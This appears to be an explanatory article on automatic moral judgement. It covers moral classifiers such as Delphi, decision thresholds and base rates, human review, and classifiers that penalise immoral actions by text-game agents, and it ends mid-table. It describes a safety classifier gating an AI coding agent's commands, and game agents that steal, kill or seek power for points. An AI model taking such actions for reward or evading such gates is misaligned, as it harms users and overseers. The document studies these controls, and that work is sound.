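# Acting on automatic moral judgement: the risks of shallow moral classifiers and the role of human review

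## What automatic moral judgement is and how it enters a decision

Automatic moral judgement is the use of software to label what a person or a program does as acceptable or wrong. Social platforms use it to find abuse among millions of posts, software companies use it to stop their own programs from doing damage, and people ask chatbots whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. A person or another program then acts on the label. For example, a moderator closes an account, a program blocks a command, or a user decides to apologise.

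Research on automatic moral judgement is called machine ethics. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 systems that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build. Some designers work from the top down and write the rules of an ethical theory into the program. Others work from the bottom up and train a model on cases that people have already labelled, so that it predicts the label people would give to a new one. Modern systems rely heavily on examples.

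### Moral classifiers and missing context

A moral classifier is a system that takes a description of an act, a message or an image and returns a verdict on whether it is acceptable. The verdict may be a label ("unsafe"), a score between 0 and 1, or a short judgement such as "it's wrong".

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe Delphi, a research classifier that learned from 1.7 million everyday judgements. Delphi returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". It handled the added words well, but it could only do so because somebody had typed them. A user who enters only "killing a bear" still gets a firm answer, even though those words don't give enough information to decide whether the act is wrong.

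Context here means the facts outside the input that would change a competent person's judgement: intent, consent, relationship, place and history. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports that people's answers to yes-or-no questions about actions changed significantly when the surrounding circumstances were included. When few circumstances are given, people disagree. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) collected judgements of a farmer who shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. The description doesn't specify whether the stranger was armed or merely lost, and the most common of three possible answers drew only 59% of the responses.

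A shallow, or low-context, classifier judges from a short input that lacks the context needed to decide the case. Even a large, capable model is shallow in this sense when it receives one sentence and has to guess the rest. *Moral Stories* (2020) tested how much context helps by training a classifier to label actions as moral or immoral, first from the action alone and then with the relevant norm, the situation and the actor's intention added. Accuracy rose from 79–84%, depending on the test set, to 90–93%. Adding the action's consequences brought accuracy close to perfect, but this was because the people who wrote the stories tended to give good deeds happy endings, which let the model judge by the tone of the ending.

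Human judges have the same problem. The social network Bluesky attaches labels to posts it considers harmful, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 labelled posts that most of its annotators had judged safe. Some were replies that the annotators had read without the thread above them, so they couldn't assess tone or intent. Others were pictures: body art that looked like self-harm, film stills, and album covers.

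### Advice, gates and flags

A verdict can enter a decision in three ways, and they differ in who has the last word.

Moral advice is a verdict shown to a person who then makes the decision. For example, someone describes a dispute to a chatbot, reads that they were in the wrong, and chooses what to do. The person usually knows far more about the matter than the chatbot, which should be a safeguard, but they also chose which facts to type in and may have left out the awkward ones.

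A gate is a verdict that blocks or permits a program's action without a person deciding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in everyday use. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's behalf. Before a command runs, a classifier checks whether it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Until then the classifier decides, within rules that its developers and the user's organisation have set. Anthropic also added a check on whether a destination is public, private or trusted, because sending code to a team's private repository is routine but sending it to a public one may be a leak.

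A flag is a verdict that marks a person, account or message for review or sanction. Whoever receives the flag, such as a moderator or a police officer, then decides what to do, unless the operator has set the system to suspend accounts automatically. Wilde (2026) reports in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post child sexual abuse material. The detection software was right about the material but could not establish who had posted it, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

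The uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A person who follows bad moral advice requested that advice. A faulty gate mostly harms the user whose work stops or whose files disappear, though a leak or a deleted database can harm others. A mistaken flag harms the person it falsely accuses, who never requested a verdict and may not know that one exists.

### What deployed systems actually classify

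Most deployed classifiers detect specific problems, such as abuse images, threats, fraud or breaches of a platform's rules. Few operators deploy one that judges right and wrong in general. Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for harm and fraud, is typical. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026) tested the service on six harms, including romance scams, bullying and the recruitment of people to launder money. For each text, the service returns whether it detected the harm, a risk score and a recommended action, which ranges from none to immediate intervention.

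A system like this has the same form as a general moral classifier. Both take a short input and return a verdict, and somebody must choose how high a score has to be to trigger action. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) could therefore put seven existing test collections into a single "flag" or "do not flag" format, although six concern harmful content and the seventh, Ethics, consists of described actions that people had labelled moral or immoral. It tested general-purpose language models on all seven.

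Hu left Ethics out when testing four dedicated guards, which are models that developers build only to moderate content, because judging actions falls outside their purpose. Their coverage can be narrow even within content moderation. One guard, ShieldGemma, has a policy that covers four types of harm, and it missed 50.2% of the harmful items in the comparison. A narrow classifier does have the advantage that its operator has a written policy, so a reviewer can check a disputed verdict against it. The bear example has no written policy, so a reviewer could only check the verdict against what people would say if asked.

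A classifier that answers a narrower question still needs context. Tuzhykov labelled his test messages by who was speaking. A scammer's message counted as harmful, while a bank's warning about the same scam counted as harmless, even when the two used mostly the same words. Tuteliq handled the warnings well and flagged none of the educational texts. It caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm. Tuzhykov had sent those reports without using the service's optional settings for specifying the type of text, so the gap is partly due to missing context.

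### Choosing when to act

A score affects a decision only after an operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system or its operator acts. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent case treated as wrong, and a false negative is a harmful case let through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Decision theory has a standard rule for the trade, which Elkan (2001) set out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that the case is one of real wrongdoing, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the case is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper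 choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding when to treat a patient who may be ill.

How sure a decision-maker must be before acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a platform's managers consider closing an innocent person's account nine times as bad as leaving a guilty person's account open. The threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the platform should close an account only when it is at least 90% sure of guilt. Now suppose the action is to have a member of staff read a message that might be a threat to someone's life. Reading a harmless message wastes a few minutes, and the managers consider missing a real threat 99 times as bad. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, so staff should read the message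 even if there is only a 1% chance that it is a threat. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The harm done by an error depends on the action taken, so a single classifier may need one threshold for sending a case to a human reader and a much higher one for imposing a ban. The harm need not be financial. Someone has to decide how bad it is to accuse an innocent person, because training data can't determine that.

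The formula requires p to be a real probability, and classifier scores often are not. Hu tested six small, open general-purpose models, well behind the current leaders, and found that all of them were right less often than their confidence implied. He could correct most of this overconfidence with a simple rescaling of the scores, but an operator who skips that step and sets the threshold at 0.9 will act on cases that are much less certain than nine in ten. Some developers therefore search for the best threshold by testing on past cases. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) did this for a program that picks out malicious edits, on the assumption that a false positive is worse than a false negative. Once a false positive was weighted more than 30 times as heavily, the best threshold was 1, and the classifier was no longer any use for telling good edits from bad. If the sanction is severe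 enough and the classifier mediocre enough, the least harmful policy is not to use the classifier.

Overall accuracy is little help in choosing a system, because it doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed harmful content. In Hu's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful and no more than 5% of the content is harmful, OLMo's errors still do the least total harm of the six general-purpose models, because it seldom flags anything.

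### Rare harms and false flags

That result depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. On most platforms the base rate is very low, which strongly affects precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and favorable to the classifier.

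| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,099 | about 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 1,099 flags, 99 are correct. Precision is about 9%, so about ten out of every eleven flagged people or messages are innocent, even though the classifier is wrong about only one item in a thousand. Harmless items are so common that the tiny fraction flagged by mistake far outnumbers the harmful items.

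Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful items, its precision would still be about 9%, but halving the rate of false flags to 0.05% would raise precision to about 17%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for intruders.

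Measured error rates also show that most flags can be wrong when harmful messages are rare. On Tuzhykov's English test set, where about half the messages were harmful, Tuteliq's detector for social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information) caught 92.5% of harmful messages and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, so 95.7% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, on a platform where one message in a hundred is harmful, only about 18% of flags would be correct. Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which allows for the small size of the test, is 8.3%. General-purpose models can do worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts, while gemma3 flagged 55.1% in one of the set-ups tested. Even if gemma3 had found every post that the annotators flagged, more than nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong.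 Another model in the comparison, Gemini 3.5, flagged less than 6% of posts in every set-up.

A classifier's scores can mislead in the same way as its flags. Suppose developers train a system on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and it gives a message a score of 0.9. Elkan proved how to adjust such a score when the base rate changes. If only one message in a hundred is harmful in actual use, the 0.9 becomes a probability of about 0.08. An operator who reads the raw score as a probability and closes accounts at 0.9 would close this sender's account even though the odds are more than ten to one that the message is harmless.

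An operator can estimate how many of its flags are wrong by having people label a random sample of flagged items, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. Estimating how many violations it missed takes much more work. Missed violations may make up one in a thousand of the items still on display, so reviewers have to read a great many harmless posts to find a few.

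A flag can be useful even when its precision is low. In the invented example, a flagged item has about a 9% chance of being harmful, against 0.01% for an item picked at random. That is far above the 1% threshold for having someone read a message, and far below the 90% threshold for closing an account. These figures support having a person review flagged items before any sanction, provided that the person can tell the 99 harmful items from the thousand harmless ones.

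### The person who reviews the verdict

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve the machine's output, or can overturn it, before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the term only when no output can take effect without the person, and describe someone who can only step in and veto as "on the loop".

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence counts against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this error, overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and acting on its incorrect advice.

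## Delphi: a classifier trained on 1.7 million everyday judgements

Unlike most deployed classifiers, Delphi judges everyday acts of any kind. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built it to test how well a language model could predict people's moral judgements. They published its error rates and three attempts to repair it, so outsiders can see in some detail what a general moral classifier learns and where it fails.

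### How the researchers built Delphi

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of short descriptions paired with verdicts. The researchers assembled it from five existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers, who are people paid to do small tasks online. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, give the size of each part:

| Source dataset | What it contains | Examples in the Norm Bank |
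|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of acts to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| Ethics | Clear-cut everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

The 1.7 million examples contain far fewer separate human judgements. About 87% of the examples came from Social Chemistry, which holds only 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The researchers multiplied these by rewording them. For example, they paired "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" with the answer "yes, it's ok", then reversed the statement and paired it with "no, it's ok". They also turned statements into questions, attached background details and varied the grammar, so that Delphi could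 handle different phrasings of the same thing.

The researchers built Delphi on UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B with extra training on common-sense questions, because they reasoned that moral judgement often needs practical knowledge. For example, a system can't judge whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin unless it has learned that sockets are dangerous. The extra training helped little. A Delphi built directly on T5-11B was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate at telling bad acts from the rest.

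Delphi has two modes. In yes/no mode, it takes a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and returns agreement or disagreement, along with a short phrase ("no, women can"). In free-form mode, it takes a description of an act and returns one of three classes (good, bad, or discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the person), along with a phrase such as "it's rude". Neither mode produces reasons or requests for more information.

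### From public demo to journal paper

The Allen Institute put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, together with a first paper. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) recounts that social media users began posting Delphi's mistakes almost immediately. The team then changed the website to make clear that Delphi was a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop it returning racist and sexist verdicts. The public eventually sent Delphi more than four million queries.

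By January 2022 each answer carried a notice that Delphi extrapolated from a survey of US crowdworkers and might be offensive, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). The researchers also said that neither the model nor the demo was meant to give moral advice. An expanded preprint followed, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025.

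### What the tests measured

The best-known result is that Delphi's verdicts agreed with crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of the Norm Bank items tested, all of which the researchers had kept out of training. This figure averages 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes/no answers. The researchers showed each answer in a random sample to three crowdworkers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. This is a looser test than asking whether crowdworkers would choose the same answer independently.

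Delphi scored lower, at 80.4%, on a stricter measure that required it to choose between good, discretionary and bad. Its accuracy rose to 93.5% when the researchers merged good and discretionary, so about two thirds of its errors concerned whether an act was praiseworthy or merely permissible. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66.1% on the merged version. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored 60.2% and 79.5% on the headline test without any worked examples. Both models are long out of date, so these scores are no guide to current chatbots.

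The researchers drew the held-out items from the same sources as the training items and put them through the same templates. High accuracy therefore shows that Delphi learned patterns that carry over to new items of the same kind. Many of those items are also easy. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues report that a model trained on 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. These figures don't measure the error rate on questions that the Norm Bank hardly contains, and members of the public asked many such questions.

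The researchers therefore wrote 259 further situations by hand, starting with a simple act and adding details that should change the verdict. Mowing the lawn late at night was "rude", for instance, but "okay" for someone living in the middle of nowhere. Delphi's verdicts were right 88.7% of the time. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but it moved by the right amount in only 74.5% of cases. An error of size can matter as much as one of direction if a system acts at a threshold, because a score that drops too little may still trigger the action.

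As in the bear example, Delphi made good use of added details. But the set was small, Delphi's own developers wrote it, and it didn't test whether Delphi could recognise that a description lacked a decisive fact.

The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as bias, though they noted that some errors might come from misunderstood language. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall and on 6.07% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor or homeless people. It made no errors on statements about gender or sexual orientation.

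Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall failure rate to 0.2%. One explanation is that the original wording can be read as describing the world as it is, where many poor people can't exercise their rights. The researchers took the drop as a sign that Delphi had learned people's ideals as well as their prejudices. This sensitivity to wording is also a risk for anyone relying on the verdicts, because most users wouldn't expect that one word to matter.

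### Unusual questions and changed wording

Delphi makes some mistakes that people would rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example. A person sees at once that new jobs can't outweigh mass murder. Delphi has no separate step for weighing costs against benefits, and the researchers found that the Norm Bank contained too few examples of such trade-offs. Collections of everyday dilemmas, such as letters to advice columns, leave out some of the easiest moral questions because people rarely ask them.

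Delphi's judgements about other cultures are similarly patchy. It correctly returned that kissing on the cheek as a greeting is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive. The user had supplied the relevant context by naming the country, but Delphi had not learned the local custom.

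Small changes of wording could also reverse a verdict. Nautilus found that Delphi rated "Telling a Christian that God does not exist" as okay but rated saying the same to a Muslim as wrong. Delphi labelled a fecal transplant, an effective medical treatment, "disgusting", and when the magazine's writer entered "Do something disgusting", it returned "It's wrong". A person might give either answer, but together they imply that a patient is wrong to accept the treatment.

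Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi contradicted itself. For example, it disagreed both with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and with the statement that such an action may be wrong. It also had trouble separating morality from taste. The team gave it 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Delphi labelled 11 of them wrong, although people had rated the behaviours at an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

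### The moral outlook behind the answers

The developers had not programmed any moral theory into Delphi, but a system that generalises from examples may still learn one. To find out whether Delphi had, Fraser and colleagues adapted questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Because Delphi could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, they rewrote each item as several statements and averaged the results. In one questionnaire, each of 44 items became ten prompts.

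Delphi's answers reflected a fairly consistent outlook. They ranked personal autonomy above both religious purity and duties to the community, and gave most weight to care and fairness and least to loyalty. They endorsed every item stating that all people's welfare matters equally, and none stating that a greater good can justify harming someone. Surveys associate these views with young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and the people who labelled the data roughly fit that description, as far as is known.

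Delphi's judgements of specific cases did not always fit the outlook. It judged it acceptable to divert a runaway streetcar so that it killed one worker instead of five, even though this harms one person to benefit others. It judged it unacceptable to push a man off a bridge to achieve the same result, and gave the same verdict on eight other sacrifices of one person for a group. It also judged it wrong for a family to eat their own dog after a car had killed it, which people who base their ethics on autonomy and harm usually don't consider immoral.

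The link to the labellers is plausible but indirect, because none of the source datasets recorded its workers' politics and the team relied on general studies of the same labour market. Any questionnaire score is also uncertain, since Delphi's answers are sensitive to wording. Their wider point holds regardless. A system that applies its verdicts to everyone should treat like cases alike, because it works more like a policy than like a friend's moral opinions, in which people forgive some inconsistency.

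### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics argue that better accuracy would not solve the problem. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) makes four main claims about systems like Delphi: they judge acts without considering the situation, they replace debate with an average, their predictions work as prescriptions, and nobody is accountable for their verdicts. The developers' papers contain at least a partial reply to each.

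Talat and colleagues point out that many of Delphi's inputs don't describe a particular event. "Stealing money if you are bored" specifies no thief, victim or amount. Even a complete description may not be enough, because people choose differently when they read about a dilemma than when they act it out in virtual reality. Short texts can also leave unclear what kind of question is being asked. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice.

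Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture of moral and other norms by citing psychologists who find no clear boundary between morality and social convention. This defence suits judgements about manners better than judgements about allergies. On missing context, their best evidence is the set of 259 situations, which shows that Delphi responds to details when they are added. But the objection concerns details that nobody adds, and the developers' only real answer to it is a later system that asks for them.

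The claim about averaging is based on a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close because the ox had a true weight and errors in both directions cancelled out. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no such measurable answer, so averaging opinions only yields the majority view. Majorities have supported slavery, and many people in parts of Europe still hold prejudices against Roma. Societies corrected some of these views because dissenters could argue against them, but people cannot argue with a trained model.

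In reply, Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, draw on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgements about cases and looking for the principles they share. Twenty years later he added that principles of justice must also be able to overrule common opinion, and that judgements and principles should be adjusted in light of each other until they fit, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The developers accept that Delphi carries out only the first half of this process, and they propose hybrid systems that add top-down rules.

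This is largely a concession that the majority can be wrong, but the dispute over who corrects it remains. In Rawls's method, people revise their own principles and judgements after reflection, whereas in a hybrid system the developers choose the rules, and a user who objects has no more say than before.

The third dispute is about whether Delphi's answers are descriptive claims, which report what people think, or normative claims, which state what people ought to do. Jiang and colleagues call their aim strictly descriptive, saying that Delphi predicts what US crowdworkers would say and that the team doesn't endorse the answers. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is a normative statement whoever produces it. They add that a description can include conflicting opinions, but giving a verdict means choosing between them.

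An early version of the Delphi demo responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version responded with "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compare these answers with a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal. A descriptive answer would have reported this split, while either verdict leaves out the views of tens of millions of people.

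The developers' own work also goes beyond description. Their human-rights test counted every denial of equal rights as an error, a standard that suits a fair system but not a survey of people who may be prejudiced. They also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, and other researchers used it to steer game-playing agents. The descriptive label is accurate for the research question, but not when Delphi's output is used to choose what happens next, as it was in these stories and games.

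Publishing the full range of opinion would answer part of this objection. But Fraser and colleagues note that knowing 70% of people consider an act right and 30% wrong doesn't settle what a machine should do. Someone still has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable.

Talat and colleagues' last claim is that Delphi obscures responsibility, because its verdicts appear to come from the public but express views that no person or company holds. Crowdworkers can defend or withdraw their own judgements, but they have no control over how Delphi combines thousands of them into verdicts on cases none of the workers saw. Anyone harmed by a decision based on such a verdict would struggle to find someone to contest it with.

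Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, respond mainly by limiting its intended use. They write that it isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and they released the code and data for others to examine. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a disclaimer doesn't bind the next person who builds a product on the released model. The objection is weaker against an operator who openly adopts a classifier, since a company that closes accounts based on a verdict is responsible for closing them. But the company can't properly answer the account holder unless it can explain the verdict, and Delphi gives no reasons.

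### Three attempts at repair

The simplest repair was to train Delphi on more data. For Delphi+, the researchers took 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demo, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if necessary, and the researchers added the results to the training data.

Delphi+ fixed many of the gaps that the public had found. Failures on the human-rights statements fell from 1.30% to 0.68%, and those about socioeconomic groups fell from 6.07% to 2.02%. Errors about religious groups rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, although both figures are small. Accuracy on the Norm Bank barely changed. The method depends on someone finding each kind of gap first, which is acceptable in a public demo but harmful in a system that is already closing accounts.

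Delphi-Hybrid adds explicit reasoning. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it splits the description into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child"), generates paraphrases, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. A separate program predicts likely circumstances and consequences, which the system uses to apply ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. The system then places all these judgements as points in what Jiang and colleagues call a moral constraint graph, and draws a line between any two that contradict each other.

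The system then looks for the best set of judgements to keep, by solving:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgement. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. Delphi's verdicts on the full description and its paraphrases have weight 3, while verdicts on fragments and the results of Gert's rules have weight 1. Dropping Delphi's original verdict therefore loses 3 points and gains 1 for each contradiction removed, so it raises the total only if that verdict contradicts at least four of the remaining judgements. A majority vote among the remaining judgements gives the final answer.

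For "mass genocide for greater good", the fragment "achieve a greater good" was judged positive, but paraphrases of the whole phrase and the rule against killing were judged negative, as was the final verdict. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank items.

The larger benefit is that a reviewer can see which rule or fragment led to a verdict and challenge it, which partly answers the accountability objection. The choice of rules is still open to dispute, and the researchers say they used Gert's to show that the method works, without endorsing his theory. Delphi-Hybrid also still receives only the user's sentence, so it fills in the circumstances with what is typical, which may not match the actual case.

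The third system, *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), is trained to respond to a description with a question about missing facts. For "offering a cup of coffee", a useful question is who received it, because giving coffee to a colleague is polite, but giving it to a toddler is dangerous. Asking when it happened is less useful, because the answer would rarely change the judgement.

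The researchers collected about 33,000 questions from crowdworkers and trained one model to write questions and another to invent answers. For each question, the second model invents one answer that should strengthen the original verdict and one that should weaken it. Delphi then rates the situation with each answer added, giving probabilities for bad, okay and good. The question-writing model's reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Over many rounds, the model learns to ask questions whose answers could change the verdict.

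This worked to some extent. Human raters could think of both a strengthening and a weakening answer for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34% for a model without the reward training and 37% for one that always asked "why". When the researchers gave Delphi these answers, 25% of them reversed its verdict.

Another method in the comparison generated many questions and picked the one that shifted Delphi's judgement most. It produced more reversals (33%), but raters could think of answers in both directions for only 35% of its questions. The questions that change Delphi's verdict are therefore not always the ones that would change a person's, and Pyatkin and colleagues warn that relying on Delphi's probabilities can introduce its errors into the questions.

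They also limited conversations to three turns because the program that merges each answer into the description began to produce poor sentences after that. The first two questions usually covered the most important gaps. Still, there is seldom one obvious question to ask. When five crowdworkers each wrote a question about the same situation, at least two wrote exactly the same one in only about 10% of cases.

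ClarifyDelphi comes closest to solving the problem of missing context, if the person answering its questions knows the facts and reports them honestly. A platform that scores a stranger's message would have to contact the sender before acting to get those answers.

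## Moral classifiers that steer a program's own actions

A program that chooses its own actions can run each option through a moral classifier before acting, without a person checking the result. Researchers tried this early on in text adventure games, where the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open door". These games give a program many chances to steal and kill without harming real people.

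In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 adventure games by Infocom, a 1980s games company. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant action. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Theft rates 2 and murder 3. In expert solutions to the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral, so a program that only pursues points may behave badly.

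### How a verdict changes the choice

The game-playing agent uses a small language model to propose commands that might make sense in the scene. A second network then estimates each command's value Q(c, a), the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation c. The agent usually picks a command with a high value.

The researchers added a classifier, a language model called RoBERTa that they had trained on ETHICS. This is a collection of moral questions in five parts: justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. They used the common-sense part, which consists of straightforward everyday scenarios with a label for right or wrong. The program puts "I" in front of the proposed command and a full stop after it, and the classifier returns a score f(a) for how immoral the sentence is. The agent then replaces each value with:

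Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty γ to 10, large enough to rule out most flagged actions, and τ to 0.39. At that threshold the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a test on the games.

In an invented example, the agent has two options. "Steal lamp" has a value of 6 and an immorality score of 0.80, while "open door" has a value of 4 and a score of 0.05. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, so without the classifier it steals the lamp 88% of the time. With the classifier, the score of 0.80 is above the 0.39 threshold, so the value of stealing drops to 6 − 10 = −4, and the agent steals the lamp about once in 3,000 tries.

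If the classifier had flagged both commands, both values would have dropped by 10 and the agent would have stolen the lamp 88% of the time, as before. The penalty only helps when the agent has an option that the classifier does not flag.

### Results in the Jiminy Cricket games

Hendrycks and colleagues measured harm by adding up the severity of everything the agent did to others in a playthrough. The classifier reduced the average by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, which doesn't match its table.) Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. The agent's progress hardly changed, going from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available points.

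The small loss of points is only limited reassurance, because the agents got stuck early with or without a classifier. The expert solutions, which finish the games, scored 14.12 for harm. A program that got that far would face many more scenes where the points depend on doing something wrong, and these results don't show how many points it would lose there because of the penalty.

The researchers also replaced the classifier with their own labels, which made every verdict correct by the test's standard. Harm dropped to 0.13 and progress to 3.52%, so the penalty works very well when the verdicts are right. The real classifier left in place about 59% of the harm that correct verdicts would have prevented. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, it would score the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

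The training data mattered too. A classifier trained on the well-being part of ETHICS left more harm overall (2.44), but slightly less of the most serious kind. Replacing the threshold with a penalty proportional to the score also did worse, because the classifier's small errors then affected every choice.

### Delphi as a guide for game-playing agents

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used Delphi in place of the small classifier. Delphi was too large to run at every step of a game, so the researchers applied it while training the model that proposes commands. That model learned from recorded playthroughs of other games. Delphi took each recorded command and the two most recent passages of game text as input, and estimated the probability that the act was bad. The researchers then weighted each example by 1 − P(bad).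 A command that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad counted a tenth as much as one it rated 0%, so the model learned to propose such commands less often.

On the Jiminy Cricket games, this agent scored 1.26 for harm, against 1.48 for the agent with the RoBERTa penalty and 2.35 for an agent with no moral guidance. These scores ignore severity, so they are lower than the earlier ones. The agent also made the most progress, at 3.76%. The paper's headline figure of 25% less harm refers to harm per percentage point of the game completed; harm itself was 15% lower than the RoBERTa agent's.

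The team also trained a version to prefer actions that Delphi rated as bad. It did more harm, as expected, but it also made less progress (3.49%), so playing well did not simply require behaving badly.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues then checked the labels that both studies had used as the standard. They showed crowdworkers 210 scenes, each with the 15 turns leading up to it, and the workers agreed with the good-or-bad label only 67% of the time. The original labels were designed to disregard circumstances, so breaking into a house always counts as bad. Even an agent with a perfect score on these games would therefore follow judgements that many people reject once they know the context.

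### MACHIAVELLI and the price of good conduct

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger test of the same kind. It has 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. The labels cover deception, killing, spying and other violations, as well as gaining power and reducing others' well-being. Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience" subtracts a penalty from the value of flagged actions, as in Jiminy Cricket, but uses separate classifiers for immorality, power-seeking and loss of well-being.

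In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained this agent again on ten of the games. They scored violations on a scale where an agent choosing at random gets 100. The conscience reduced violations from 162 to 106 and points from 29.7% to 27.7% of the maximum.

| Study | Games | Harm without and with the classifier | Share of points without and with it |
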